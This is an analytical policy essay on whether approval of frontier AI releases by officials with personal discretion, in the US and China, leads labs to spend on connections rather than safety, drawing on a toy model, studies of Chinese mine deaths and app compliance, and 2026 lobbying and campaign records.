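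Events in 2026 make it harder to say who favored whom. The Commerce Department approved the sale of about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba, according to records described in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, pressed staff to speed up the H200 approvals. Some of those approvals went ahead over other agencies' objections, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kessler may have been doing Nvidia a favor, or he may only have been carrying out a decision the president had already made.

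Nvidia's access to the president did not always get it what it wanted either. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in November that Trump had approved curbs on Nvidia's sales to China three times and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stalled them. Export approvals also did not guarantee large sales. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China also required import licenses, which it granted case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had received their first deliveries but had to keep most of their US allowance outside the mainland.

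Outsiders may never learn how much personal access mattered. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang answered "I do not recall" 138 times and routinely deletes his messages.

### What AI approval has in common with these systems

The American list of trusted partners is the closest match to the tariff exemptions. In both cases an executive branch office chooses among many applicants, weighs something as broad as the national interest, and answers to no independent inspector. If the results on donations apply to AI at all, they are more likely to apply to that list than to the NSA's benchmark, where officials have less to interpret because they have a model's score.

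Parts of Anthropic's settlement with the government resemble the chip deals. The company promised a share of its computing power for joint research, which looks more like a payment in kind, although the research could make later models safer. The new filter, however, addressed the danger officials had complained about.

Intermediaries are also appearing. Six American companies must hire outside auditors by the end of December, and Chinese startups already pay consultants to help with their filings. An auditor or consultant could become valuable simply because officials trust them, as underwriters with the right contacts may have in Shenzhen, but there is no evidence yet that this has happened in AI. Officials may also favor the applicant that is easiest to defend, as Chinese purchasing officials did. For example, it is safer for officials to put a large bank on an early-access list than an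 unknown security firm that might use the model better.

AI approval lacks the features that allowed economists to find favoritism in tariff decisions. The tariff office published applications and refusals on a common form, which neither the White House nor the CAC does. Researchers would also need well over a thousand applications each from connected and unconnected companies to detect a gap of four percentage points around a 14.6 percent approval rate. Congress can sometimes force the release of records. The chip figures come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), which explains that Mast used powers under the Export Control Reform Act. That law might cover the correspondence over Fable 5, but a voluntary review creates no license application for a committee to publish.

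When the trade office exempted a product from tariffs, every company that imported it benefited, including the applicant's competitors. Clearance for an AI model helps only its developer, so a favor is worth more to the company that receives it and does more harm to rivals.

The largest difference is in the outcomes there are to measure. The tariff and listing studies count approvals and denials, so they would miss a favor like Northfield's, which was a faster approval. Registration in Shenzhen looks fair because 96 percent of applicants passed, but that rate would be the same if connected companies had passed in half the time.

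## Does relationship-based approval make companies spend less on safety?

Companies with the right donations or directors won more tariff exemptions and stock-market listings, and the same may hold for AI approvals. A lab that can get a model released partly through its connections has less reason to do safety work to win approval. How much it would cut that work depends on what officials reward and on what the lab would lose in an accident. A toy model can separate these two factors. Its numbers are invented, so it can show how the incentives interact but can't predict any real lab's budget.

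### A lab with two budgets

A lab has finished an AI model, and permission to release it would be worth $1,000 million (V). The lab chooses how much to spend on safety (s), which covers testing, safeguards and protecting the weights. It also chooses how much to spend on relationships (r), which covers lobbyists, former officials on the payroll and dinners in the capital. Officials give relationships a weight w, between 0 and 1, and give safety the rest. With s and r in millions of dollars, the chance of approval is

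P = (1 − w)(1 − e^(−s/50)) + w(1 − e^(−r/50))

Both kinds of spending have diminishing returns. A company that spends $50 million on safety gets 63 percent of the credit officials give for safety, and one that spends $100 million gets 86 percent.

The lab wants V × P − s − r to be as large as possible. It should keep adding to the safety budget until one more dollar raises the expected gain from approval by exactly one dollar. That happens when

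(1,000/50)(1 − w)e^(−s/50) = 1, which gives s = 50 ln(20(1 − w))

If officials ignore relationships (w = 0), the lab spends about $150 million on safety. It spends about $115 million if they weigh relationships and safety equally (w = 0.5), $35 million at w = 0.9, and nothing above w = 0.95. The same reasoning gives relationship spending, in millions of dollars, as r = 50 ln(20w). This spending rises from nothing at w = 0 to $115 million at w = 0.5 and $145 million at w = 0.9.

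The lab's chance of approval is 90 percent at both w = 0.5 and w = 0.9, because the lab moves its money to whatever officials reward. An outsider who saw only the approvals, as in the CAC's public notices, would not notice that the safety budget had shrunk by more than two-thirds.

A real lab has reasons to avoid accidents even if officials don't care. Suppose an accident would cost it $1,000 million in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers, and that its chance of having one is 0.1e^(−s/50), which is 10 percent with no safety spending. The toy model counts this loss whether or not officials approve the release, which is reasonable for a lab that already uses the AI model internally. The best safety budget becomes 50 ln(20(1 − w) + 2).

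| Weight on relationships (w) | Relationship spending | Safety spending if only approval matters | Safety spending with the accident loss | Chance of an accident with that spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $150m | $155m | 0.45% |
| 0.5 | $115m | $115m | $124m | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | $145m | $35m | $69m | 2.5% |
| 0.9, and connections halve the accident loss | $145m | $35m | $55m | 3.3% |

At w = 0.9, the lab's own fear of an accident doubles its safety budget, but the lab still spends less than half of what it would if officials looked only at safety. The last row covers the case where friendly officials also go easy on the lab after an accident.

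### What the result depends on

In the toy model, relationships substitute for safety, because any weight officials give to one reduces the weight they give to the other. Suppose instead that a lab needs both an introduction to get its application reviewed and good test results to get it approved. If the chance of approval is (1 − e^(−s/50)) multiplied by (1 − e^(−r/50)), the lab spends about $147 million each on safety and relationships. It wastes a lot of money on introductions, but its safety budget hardly falls. Northfield's case is similar, because the phone call only sped up its approval. Northfield could not have cut its safety team and relied on the call.

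The top row of the table also overstates how much rules encourage safety spending. It assumes officials reward every extra dollar of safety work, whereas a published standard usually sets a pass mark and gives no credit beyond it. If spending $40 million guarantees a pass, the lab stops there, because the accident loss alone would justify only $35 million. That is less than the $69 million it would spend under officials who care mostly about friendships but give some credit for every improvement. A standard can also reward the wrong kind of safety work, as China's does if the main danger is hacking.

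The result can also reverse if the person whose favor counts is afraid of an accident. A president who expects voters to blame the White House for a disaster may prefer cautious labs. If half of the relationship weight at w = 0.9 goes to labs with a careful record, the lab spends $128 million on safety. A nervous leader might instead drop any friend whose product causes a disaster, which would increase a connected lab's loss from an accident. That loss would need to rise tenfold, to $10,000 million, before the lab at w = 0.9 spent as much on safety as the lab at w = 0.

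Algebra can't show which of these cases is common. Companies in older and more dangerous industries provide some evidence, most of it from China.

### Former mayors and workers' deaths

Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied publicly traded Chinese companies in nine hazardous industries, including coal mining, chemicals, metals and construction, from 2008 to 2013. They started in 2008 because the government tightened the rules on reporting workplace deaths that year. They collected death counts from company reports, checked them against the safety regulator's accident records, and took the construction figures from a ministry's database. This gave them 1,332 deaths over 1,475 company-years. They counted a company as connected if its chairman, its chief executive or one of their deputies had been mayor or vice mayor of the company's city, or had held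 at least that rank in the provincial or central government.

Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, and the others had 0.024. But connected companies were also larger, more often in state hands, and more common in construction and coal mining. Fisman and Wang therefore controlled for state ownership, sales, profitability, investment, industry, province and year. They also picked out the companies that gained or lost a connected executive during the period and compared each company with itself, with and without the connection. Under each approach a connection went with about 0.05 extra deaths per 1,000 employees, which makes the death rate at connected companies two to three times the rate at the others, depending on the sample. (In a 2013 draft, Fisman and Wang had put it at five times, a figure that the final version replaces.)

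Connections may let companies spend less on safety by keeping inspectors away, though they seem to give no protection after a fatal accident. Among companies that gained or lost a connection, newspapers reported a major safety violation in 4.6 percent of the unconnected company-years without a fatal accident, and in none of the connected ones. In years with a fatal accident, the rates were 16 percent for connected companies and 15.8 percent for the others. The gap in years without a fatal accident could be chance, because major violations are rare (a gap that large would turn up about one time in nine with no real difference). Pollution fines are firmer evidence of protection. Regulators fined connected companies in 7.1 percent of company-years and unconnected ones in 17 percent.

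These findings contradict the toy model's assumption that connections might halve a lab's accident loss. Connected companies lost more than others after a fatal accident. Their shares fell by about 8 percent relative to those of unconnected companies over the next 30 trading days. Their usual advantage in profits disappeared the following year, and many of them lost the connected executive. The larger loss should have made these companies more careful, yet more of their workers died, apparently because the lack of inspections outweighed it. The people making the decisions may also have felt little of the loss. In 19 of the 26 cases where a company lost its connection in the year after a fatal accident, the executive moved to another senior corporate job.

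Fisman and Wang explain the inspections with a model of the inspector's choice. Suppose a company that skimps on safety has a 10 percent chance of a fatal accident in each of two periods, and so a 19 percent chance of at least one. An inspection is then worthwhile for the inspector only if the trouble it causes them is less than 19 percent of the career damage that a fatal accident would do. Inspecting an ordinary company causes little trouble, but inspecting one whose vice-chairman used to run the city may cause more than that. If it does, no inspector ever comes and the company skimps every time.

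If this is right, anything that makes deaths more damaging to the inspector's career should reduce deaths most at connected companies. Some provinces made officials' promotion depend on meeting safety targets. In provinces that adopted such a rule during the period, the death rate afterward was 86 percent lower at connected companies and 30 percent lower at unconnected ones. After controls, the rule removed almost all of the difference in death rates between the two groups. Connected companies in these provinces were also less likely than others to pay pollution fines, so they may have begun using their influence on a different regulator instead.

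The 86 percent figure is less certain than the main finding because officials with a target have a reason to hide deaths. A later study, *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang 2017), examines the yearly limits on accidental deaths that Beijing gave each province. Reported full-year totals cluster just below the limit and drop off sharply above it, while totals through September show no such break. According to one newspaper report, officials could keep a road death out of the count by making sure a badly injured victim survived for more than seven days. Some of the improvement at connected companies may therefore reflect better concealment. Concealment is less of a problem for the main finding because accidents that killed three or more people, which are much harder to hide, were also about three times as common at connected companies.

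Fisman and Wang had data on deaths but not on safety budgets, so we can reasonably infer, but not confirm, that connected companies spent less on safety. The government required construction companies to set aside 2 percent of project costs for safety, and the requirement for chemical companies averaged 0.7 percent of revenue. Connected companies earned about one percentage point more on their assets, and skipping part of the safety work could explain much of that difference. The higher profits are also evidence against the idea that former officials are just bad managers.

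A harder objection is that companies choose when to hire a former vice mayor. A company might do so because it needs permits for a large new site, and new sites are dangerous. Fisman and Wang found no link between connections and either sales or employment among companies whose connections changed, which makes this explanation less likely. But companies do not choose executives at random, and Fisman and Wang do not claim to have proved cause and effect.

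### Regulators who come from the province

Jia and Nie (2017), in *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, studied officials' local connections in coal mining. In March 1998 the Chinese government handed management of its key state coal mines to the provinces, and in February 2001 it took back safety supervision. Jia and Nie found that death rates were higher under provincial control, and that the increase was larger where the responsible regulator was a native of the province.

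They reason that a deal to ignore dangerous practices is illegal, so both sides need to trust each other, and trust comes more easily to people from the same place. *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*, an early draft (Jia and Nie, 2011), covers all 71 vice governors responsible for workplace safety from 1995 to 2005, who also controlled permission to produce coal. During the years of provincial control, death rates were about twice as high in provinces where this vice governor was a native. Higher output doesn't explain the difference, because death rates tended to be lower where production was higher.

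Loyalty alone may make a vice governor who grew up in a mining province slower to close a mine that employs half a town. Jia and Nie's measure cannot distinguish this from a corrupt deal, though the result for the miners is the same. The study avoids one weakness of the work on executives, because mining companies did not choose when Beijing would hand over control.

American coal mines provide a check on the accident loss in the toy model. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, by Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, uses mine disasters as events that raise the expected cost of future accidents for other mines in the same state. In the second year after a disaster, accident rates at those mines were 18 to 80 percent lower, and productivity was 11 percent lower. Mining companies do give up output to improve safety when accidents become more expensive for them.

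### Connected companies that comply more

A tie to the government can also push a company toward obeying the law. In *State Ownership and Corporate Compliance*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied China's Cybersecurity Law, which requires companies to fix security flaws in their products promptly and report them. They used data from a security firm that had tested every version of the country's most popular Android apps for the same 120 kinds of flaw. They matched 6,211 of these apps to the companies behind them and traced how much of each company the state owned, directly or through other companies. They then compared how the number of flaws changed after June 2016, when the law passed its second reading with specific fines attached.

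The average app had about 26 flaws. Flaws fell by about 1.7 more in apps from companies at least half owned by the state than in apps from private companies. The difference came from companies within three steps of a state body in the chain of ownership, where flaws fell by about three more than at private companies. More distant state-owned companies showed no clear change. This fits the explanation that Lin and colleagues prefer, which is that the state can appoint and remove the managers of companies it controls, so managers who ignore a law the leadership cares about risk their careers.

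For companies with smaller state stakes, Lin and colleagues argue the opposite, that a weak tie protects a company without giving the state control over it. Their evidence here is much weaker. In the direct comparison, these companies improved by about 0.7 flaws less than private ones, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A curve fitted to all the companies has its worst point at about 42 percent state ownership, with a margin of error that covers the entire range from none to full ownership. The result for strong ties is also somewhat uncertain, because state-owned companies' apps started with more flaws and may have had easier ones left to fix. Ownership made no measurable difference for the most dangerous flaws.

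State ownership doesn't guarantee compliance elsewhere. Lin and colleagues cite research finding that government-owned utilities in the United States were more likely than private ones to break regulations and less likely to pay fines. One government body may find it awkward to punish another. Chinese app developers were subject to a national law that Xi Jinping's government had made a priority, which is probably why state ownership constrained them.

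Political connections and compliance also went together among small companies in China. Dai, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do Chinese SMEs avoid formal employment?*, analyzed a 2018 survey of 2,664 small and medium-sized companies in six provinces. Chinese law requires employers to contribute to their workers' social insurance, which includes pensions, health care and work injury coverage, but nearly half of the companies provided none. Companies whose founders had political connections were 7.1 percentage points more likely to provide it than similar companies in the same city and industry.

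Dai and colleagues think the reason is access to money. Banks and government buyers check whether a company pays social insurance, and connected founders are more likely to get loans and contracts, so paying it is worth more to them. The gap was smaller where financial services were more widely available, as this explanation predicts. They don't claim that connections cause companies to comply. In the toy model's terms, though, a company here needs both the connection and the good record.

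The social-insurance result may differ from the findings on deaths in mines and factories because outsiders can see insurance compliance more easily. Any bank can look up a company's insurance record in a public database, but only workers and visiting inspectors can see a faulty gas detector, and connections seem to keep inspectors away. Connected companies may therefore do at least as well as others on whatever their patrons and customers can check, and worse on the rest.

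Much of a frontier lab's safety work is out of sight. A lab can easily show an official an outside auditor or a published safety report, but outsiders have a much harder time checking how well it controls the models its own staff use. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reports that researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning think labs have often not put safeguards in place for internal use. They were describing the industry in general and did not tie the problem to political connections.

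### How far mines and apps resemble frontier labs

Most people who die in mine accidents work for the mining company. They know something about the danger and can ask for higher pay or leave. An accident with a frontier model would mostly hurt people who have no dealings with the lab, such as the patients of a hospital whose computers an attacker has shut down. Suppose an accident in the toy model also does $20 billion of damage to outsiders. Their expected damage is about $91 million at w = 0 and $500 million at w = 0.9. The connected lab saves about $85 million on safety, while the expected damage to outsiders rises by more than $400 million. A lab that had to pay for all the damage would spend about $187 million on safety for that reason alone, more than it spends in any row of the table. The Chinese death rates may therefore understate how much favoritism in AI approval could harm other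 people.

In mining, accidents also lead to some correction. After workers died, newspapers reported violations at connected companies as often as at others, investors marked down the shares, and the former mayor often left. Frontier AI may get few such corrections. At the accident rates in the table, the lab at w = 0.9 would have one accident in every 40 releases, and the lab at w = 0 one in every 220. Only a few labs release models this capable, so many years could pass before anyone noticed that one approval system was five times as dangerous as the other. The first accident to reveal the difference could also be far worse than a mine explosion.

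Other differences give AI labs stronger reasons than mines to spend on safety. Business customers don't want a model that leaks their data or deletes their files, so some safety work pays for itself. Many researchers at frontier labs worry about the dangers and can easily find work at a competitor, which coal miners usually can't do. Officials also have more at stake, because a model that is very good at hacking could break into the government's own networks, while a local regulator who neglects a mine is unlikely to be hurt in an accident there. This is one reason to expect leaders like the nervous one in the toy model to be more common in AI than in mining.

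The app study is the closest parallel because it concerns software flaws that users can't see. Its finding on the most dangerous flaws is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that connections make little difference when the danger is obvious to the company. But the developers knew where their flaws were because the security firm had shared its results with them. Frontier labs have to pay to find their own flaws. A lab that expects approval anyway could save money by searching less thoroughly, and it would then honestly report that it had found nothing.

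The direction of the Chinese result on deaths probably carries over to the parts of safety work that only a determined inspector would notice, but the size of the effect doesn't. The figure of two to three times the death rate comes from heavy industry under Chinese local government, and it is little guide to how a software company would respond to the White House. The effect is also likely to be smaller where connections only speed up a review, as they did for Northfield, than where they replace it.

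### Who would report a flaw?

Relationship-based approval can make a lab less safe, even if its safety budget stays the same, by discouraging it from reporting flaws. Suppose Calder, a lab whose executives have annoyed the government, finds a way around one of its own safeguards. If it fixes the flaw quietly, and there is a 10 percent chance that the news gets out later and costs it $300 million, the expected cost of silence is $30 million. If officials would judge the flaw on its merits, reporting it costs perhaps $5 million in extra testing, and Calder reports it. But if there is a 20 percent chance that a hostile official will use the report as a reason to shut the model down, at a cost of $400 million, the expected cost of reporting rises to $85 million and Calder keeps quiet.

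These numbers are also invented, but labs now have a real example. Anthropic's Fable 5 was shut down after Amazon reported a flaw in it. Whatever the officials' motives, other labs could see that reporting a flaw might lead to a shutdown. General warnings carry a similar risk, because a hostile official can quote a lab's description of its own technology as dangerous. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) follows the company from a 19,000-word warning essay to the shutdown within six months.

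A lab that fixes a flaw without disclosing it protects only its own customers. Other labs' models may have the same flaw, as Anthropic said of the one Amazon found, and those labs would have to discover it themselves, perhaps after an attacker does. Labs may also become more reluctant to let partners test their models, since a partner's chief executive may know the treasury secretary and could report what the tests find.

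Fixed rules can discourage honesty too. The limits on accidental deaths were published and applied to every official in a province, yet the reported totals still bunched suspiciously below them. Any system that punishes people for bad news will get less of it. Personal discretion adds another problem, because the lab can't work out the punishment in advance. A company that knows a moderate flaw means a two-week repair order can decide to accept the order, while Calder has to guess how angry somebody will be.

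Friendship might help Northfield, because its engineers can describe a half-understood problem to an official they trust long before they would put it in writing, and the official may learn more that way than from any form. The toy model leaves out this advantage. But this improves safety only if the official acts on the information. When 81 miners drowned in Nandan County in southern China in July 2001, local officials helped the mine's owner hide the accident, according to Jia and Nie's draft. The head of the county had taken 3.21 million yuan (about $410,000) in bribes over the previous two years.

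Jia and Nie also found lower death rates in provinces that published more newspapers per person. They call this evidence preliminary, since the number of newspapers is a crude measure of how much journalists can uncover. Journalists eventually learned about Nandan, where 81 families were missing someone, but a weakness in a model's safeguards leaves much less evidence for a reporter to find.

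## How have AI companies changed their behavior?

AI companies have responded to officials' power over model releases by courting people in government, accommodating requests about particular models, hedging against unfavorable decisions, and resisting. Anthropic has courted, accommodated and resisted the same administration within a year. Much of this political activity is on the public record because US law requires companies to disclose what they spend on lobbying.

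Companies lobby, comply and sue under every kind of regulation, so relationship-based approval need not be the cause when AI companies do these things. One test is whether an effort would still help a company if the examiner didn't know who built the model. A stronger safeguard would help, but dinner with the president would not. Relationship-based approval is a more likely cause of the efforts that would not help.

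### Lobbying budgets

Anthropic and OpenAI both set lobbying spending records in the first quarter of 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026) and broke them in the second. The second-quarter figures below come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and Anthropic's exact total comes from Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026). The 2025 figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

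| Company | Earlier quarter | April to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8m (July to September 2025) | $5.99m | +3% |
| Google | $3.6m (July to September 2025) | $3.57m | −1% |
| Microsoft | $2m (July to September 2025) | $2.69m | about +35% |
| Anthropic | $1.6m (January to March 2026) | $1.97m | +23% |
| OpenAI | $1m (January to March 2026) | $1.2m | +20% |

Meta still led the large technology companies in the third quarter with $5.9 million, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. The newer companies kept growing. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together at about $7.5 million for the third quarter, 22 percent more than in the second and nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. (Its numbers imply a second-quarter total of about $6.1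 million, while Issue One's add up to $4.4 million for the same three companies, so the two groups must be counting differently.)

The 22 percent rise came right after the Fable shutdown and the limited launch of GPT-5.6. It was also faster than the growth over the previous nine months, which was about 9 percent a quarter based on the same numbers. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's budgets had already risen by about a fifth between the first and second quarters, and most of the second quarter had passed before Fable went offline on June 12.

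The timing also counts against the approval system as the main cause of the growth in lobbying. Anthropic raised its lobbying budget in almost every quarter from the end of 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Lobbyists received a record of almost $130 million for AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Officials had not yet held back a single model by then. Issue One points out that Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists four years ago. Companies that grow this fast would have opened Washington offices anyway, especially with at least 99 AI bills before Congress.

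Anthropic's and OpenAI's lobbying budgets grew at nearly the same rate in the spring, although only Anthropic was fighting the administration, so the quarrel probably had little effect on how much it spent. Anthropic also outspent OpenAI in both quarters but received harsher treatment. That doesn't fit well with the view of Issue One's Alix Fraser, who called the industry's spending "pay-to-play politics, plain and simple". It doesn't show that the money was useless, though, because a company in trouble has more reason to hire lobbyists.

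### Consultants and dinners

Relationship-based approval probably had more influence on whom Anthropic hired than on how much it spent. Public filings show that the company hired Ballard, a lobbying firm where the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had worked for years. The local news outlet KEYT reported that the stated purpose was to lobby on Pentagon purchasing. Axios' *Anthropic's peace talks* (2026) described "key Trumpworld consultants" on Anthropic's side and predicted a deal. An examiner who didn't know the company's name would not care where its lobbyist used to work, so hires like these are the clearest sign of a company paying for a relationship. However, they were aimed at a government customer, not yet at approval for a release.

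Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was trying to repair relations in Washington before the Pentagon dispute. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) describes his meetings in December 2025 with administration officials and senators from both parties. The company stressed a goal it shared with Trump, that America and its allies should win the AI race. On April 17, 2026, seven weeks after the Pentagon blacklisted the company, Amodei met Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute out of the meeting, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026).

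These efforts led to meetings but provided little protection. The Pentagon dispute went to court instead of ending in a deal, and eight weeks after the April meeting, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's newest models offline.

The consultants may not even have been what got Anthropic access to officials. Anthropic had just announced Mythos, its model for finding software flaws, and the Treasury and other agencies wanted to use it. A source close to the talks told Axios that going without it would be "a gift to China". The blogger Alberto (2026) argues in *How Anthropic Courted Trump* that Anthropic courted the administration by advertising the model's danger, which drew officials into overseeing AI in much the way Anthropic already favored. A warning can be sincere and still make officials want to talk to whoever issued it, so this argument is more plausible than his comparison of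 the public quarrel to professional wrestling, in which opponents only pretend to hurt each other. He made that comparison before the export controls arrived, and a company would hardly stage the loss of its newest models for more than two weeks.

Relations improved in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google sat beside Trump at a state dinner that Amodei missed because of a scheduling conflict. Trump then invited Amodei to a private dinner on September 27, their first one-on-one meeting, as Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei to have White House dinner with Trump*. When Anthropic first raised the idea months earlier, some people advised against it because they thought Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president. Curi and Caputo called such a meeting "priceless for any company" in an administration so attentive to Trump's moods and friendships.

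Two days later Amodei was back for lunch with other technology leaders, including Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026). After the lunch, Trump supported letting the industry regulate itself (Stanciuc, 2026, *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI*). The Chinese journalist 汤 (2026), in *白宫AI闭门会，史上最贵一桌饭，马斯克、黄仁勋左右护法*, reported that Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang sat on either side of the president, while Brockman and Amodei sat near the far end. Apple received no invitation. 汤 also thought Amodei had changed his message within a week, from predicting disaster to saying that America could win safely by working with the president.

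A seating plan is weak evidence, and a friendlier tone at lunch needn't mean a changed position. If the dinner was meant to win leniency, it had not obviously worked by October, when the Federal Trade Commission sent subpoenas to both Anthropic and OpenAI about recent security incidents. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of Trump's Super Intelligence Force. A company may therefore deal with Ferguson both as a partner and as the subject of an investigation.

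Customers have put effort into access too, competing for places on the trusted-partner list. Nobody has published what they spend on it.

### Campaign money

AI companies, their executives and their investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of the money went to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates.

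The two dominant networks were Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife are among its largest donors. Public First, its rival, wants stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's backing. Amodei gave $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections, as Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

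Sledge counted $50.7 million of spending by the two networks in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, whom Public First backed and Leading the Future opposed. He lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety. By late October only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which Sledge's interviewees attributed to the public's growing dislike of the industry. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts all AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 races and reports that most Republicans whom either side backed lost. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

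Any serious prospect of regulation would probably have led to most of this spending. Members of Congress don't clear models for release, but they can write or block laws. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says the larger network mainly aims to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Both networks also support candidates from both parties, which is unlikely to please a president, and Anthropic's gifts went to a cause that Trump opposed.

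The donations to Trump's inaugural committee look more like courting, because they went to the president's own project. Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, calls the fundraising "an open invitation for corporate bribery". But companies in many industries gave, and they did so well over a year before the June order on frontier models. The donations may have bought general goodwill, but they can't have been payment for the release of a model that didn't exist yet.

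### What companies offered to get models released

OpenAI began showing GPT-5.6 to officials before Anthropic withdrew Fable, and then limited the launch at their request. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a release. Staged releases were not new, though. Fox News reported in April that Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to a small group of partners over fears of misuse, nearly two months before there was any order to do so.

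Chinese developers similarly retrain their models to satisfy provincial testers. In 2024 interviews, ChinaTalk also found signs that companies stay in contact with the Cyberspace Administration after launch, much as ordinary content platforms do.

Some of these concessions reduced risk and others mainly pleased officials.

| Concession | Effect on risk | Would it help with an examiner who didn't know the company? |
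|---|---|---|
| Early access for cyber defenders | Lower if partners fix flaws before attackers get similar tools; each added partner is also another possible leak | Yes |
| Briefing officials before launch | Lower if testers find problems the company missed | Yes |
| Anthropic's new filter | Somewhat lower | Yes |
| Anthropic's promise to report serious flaws quickly | Lower if officials respond sensibly | Yes |
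| Anthropic's share of computing power for joint research | Depends on the research | Probably not |
| Anthropic's change of lead negotiator | None | No |
| Chinese developers' retraining | Fewer forbidden answers, little effect on hacking ability | Yes, because the national standard requires it |

The filter is the most concrete change. But if, as Anthropic says, other models could already produce the most worrying result in Amazon's report, the filter made the world only a little safer, because an attacker could have used one of those models instead.

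Companies would make most of the useful concessions under any system that tests models before release. The American system, however, has no published standard for when a company has offered enough. A nervous company may therefore do more safety work than a standard would require, which is an advantage of vagueness, but it may also make concessions unrelated to the danger. Anthropic's negotiators could not know whether the filter alone would be enough, so they had good reason to offer computing power too.

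### Hedging

The best-documented hedge is political. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported on October 2, a few days after the White House lunch, that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic-controlled Congress. The super PAC networks had built an arm for each party from the start. Every regulated industry does this to some extent, but a change of government matters more to a company whose approvals depend on personal ties, because it can lose those ties overnight. Hedging can also backfire. In the tariff cases that Fotak and colleagues studied, donors to Democrats won fewer exemptions from a Republican administration. There is no comparable evidence for AI.

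Other hedges are mostly analysts' guesses. ChinaTalk suggested in 2024 that some Chinese companies might focus on business customers, or launch products overseas while they waited for acceptance at home, because the hurdles for consumer products were much higher. It named no company that had done either. Selling to businesses would not reliably exempt a company from the filing, since insiders said that officials had included some business products.

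A growing number of Chinese developers have taken the lighter route of building on a model that the regulator has already accepted. To avoid the full filing, some may have dropped plans to train their own models. But many would never have trained one, and calling someone else's model is cheaper under any rules.

Launching abroad first makes sense for a Chinese company because the filing requirement applies to services for the public in China. It would be an odd choice for an American company because export controls restrict foreign users first.

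An American lab could instead keep a model for its own staff. The June order's review is tied to a planned release to trusted partners, so a lab that releases nothing doesn't need to wait for clearance. Long or unpredictable delays make this option more attractive, whether they come from slow rules or an official's mood. No lab has publicly said it kept a model in-house to avoid a review, but one that did would have little reason to announce it. Keeping models in-house would be bad for safety if, as some researchers think, labs often lack safeguards for internal use.

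Publishing a model's weights would protect a company if officials later changed their minds, since they can't recall the weights. The reported exemption for open models is another incentive to publish. But Chinese labs were publishing weights for years before the exemption existed, so it can't explain their choice, and no American company has given it as a reason. Alberto, however, expects business customers and investors to treat labs outside the review as second-class, which would push companies toward joining it.

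### Lawsuits and refusals

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's contract terms is the main case of open resistance. Axios reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline in late February, and Amodei let it pass. Anthropic then sued over its blacklisting, and its talks with the Pentagon cooled.

It behaved differently in June. The company objected publicly to the export-control letter but obeyed it the same evening, and then negotiated. It did not sue, though a customer, Legion Legaltech, did. OpenAI also accepted the limits on GPT-5.6. In a memo to employees, Altman expressed reservations and said the company had made its objection clear to the government.

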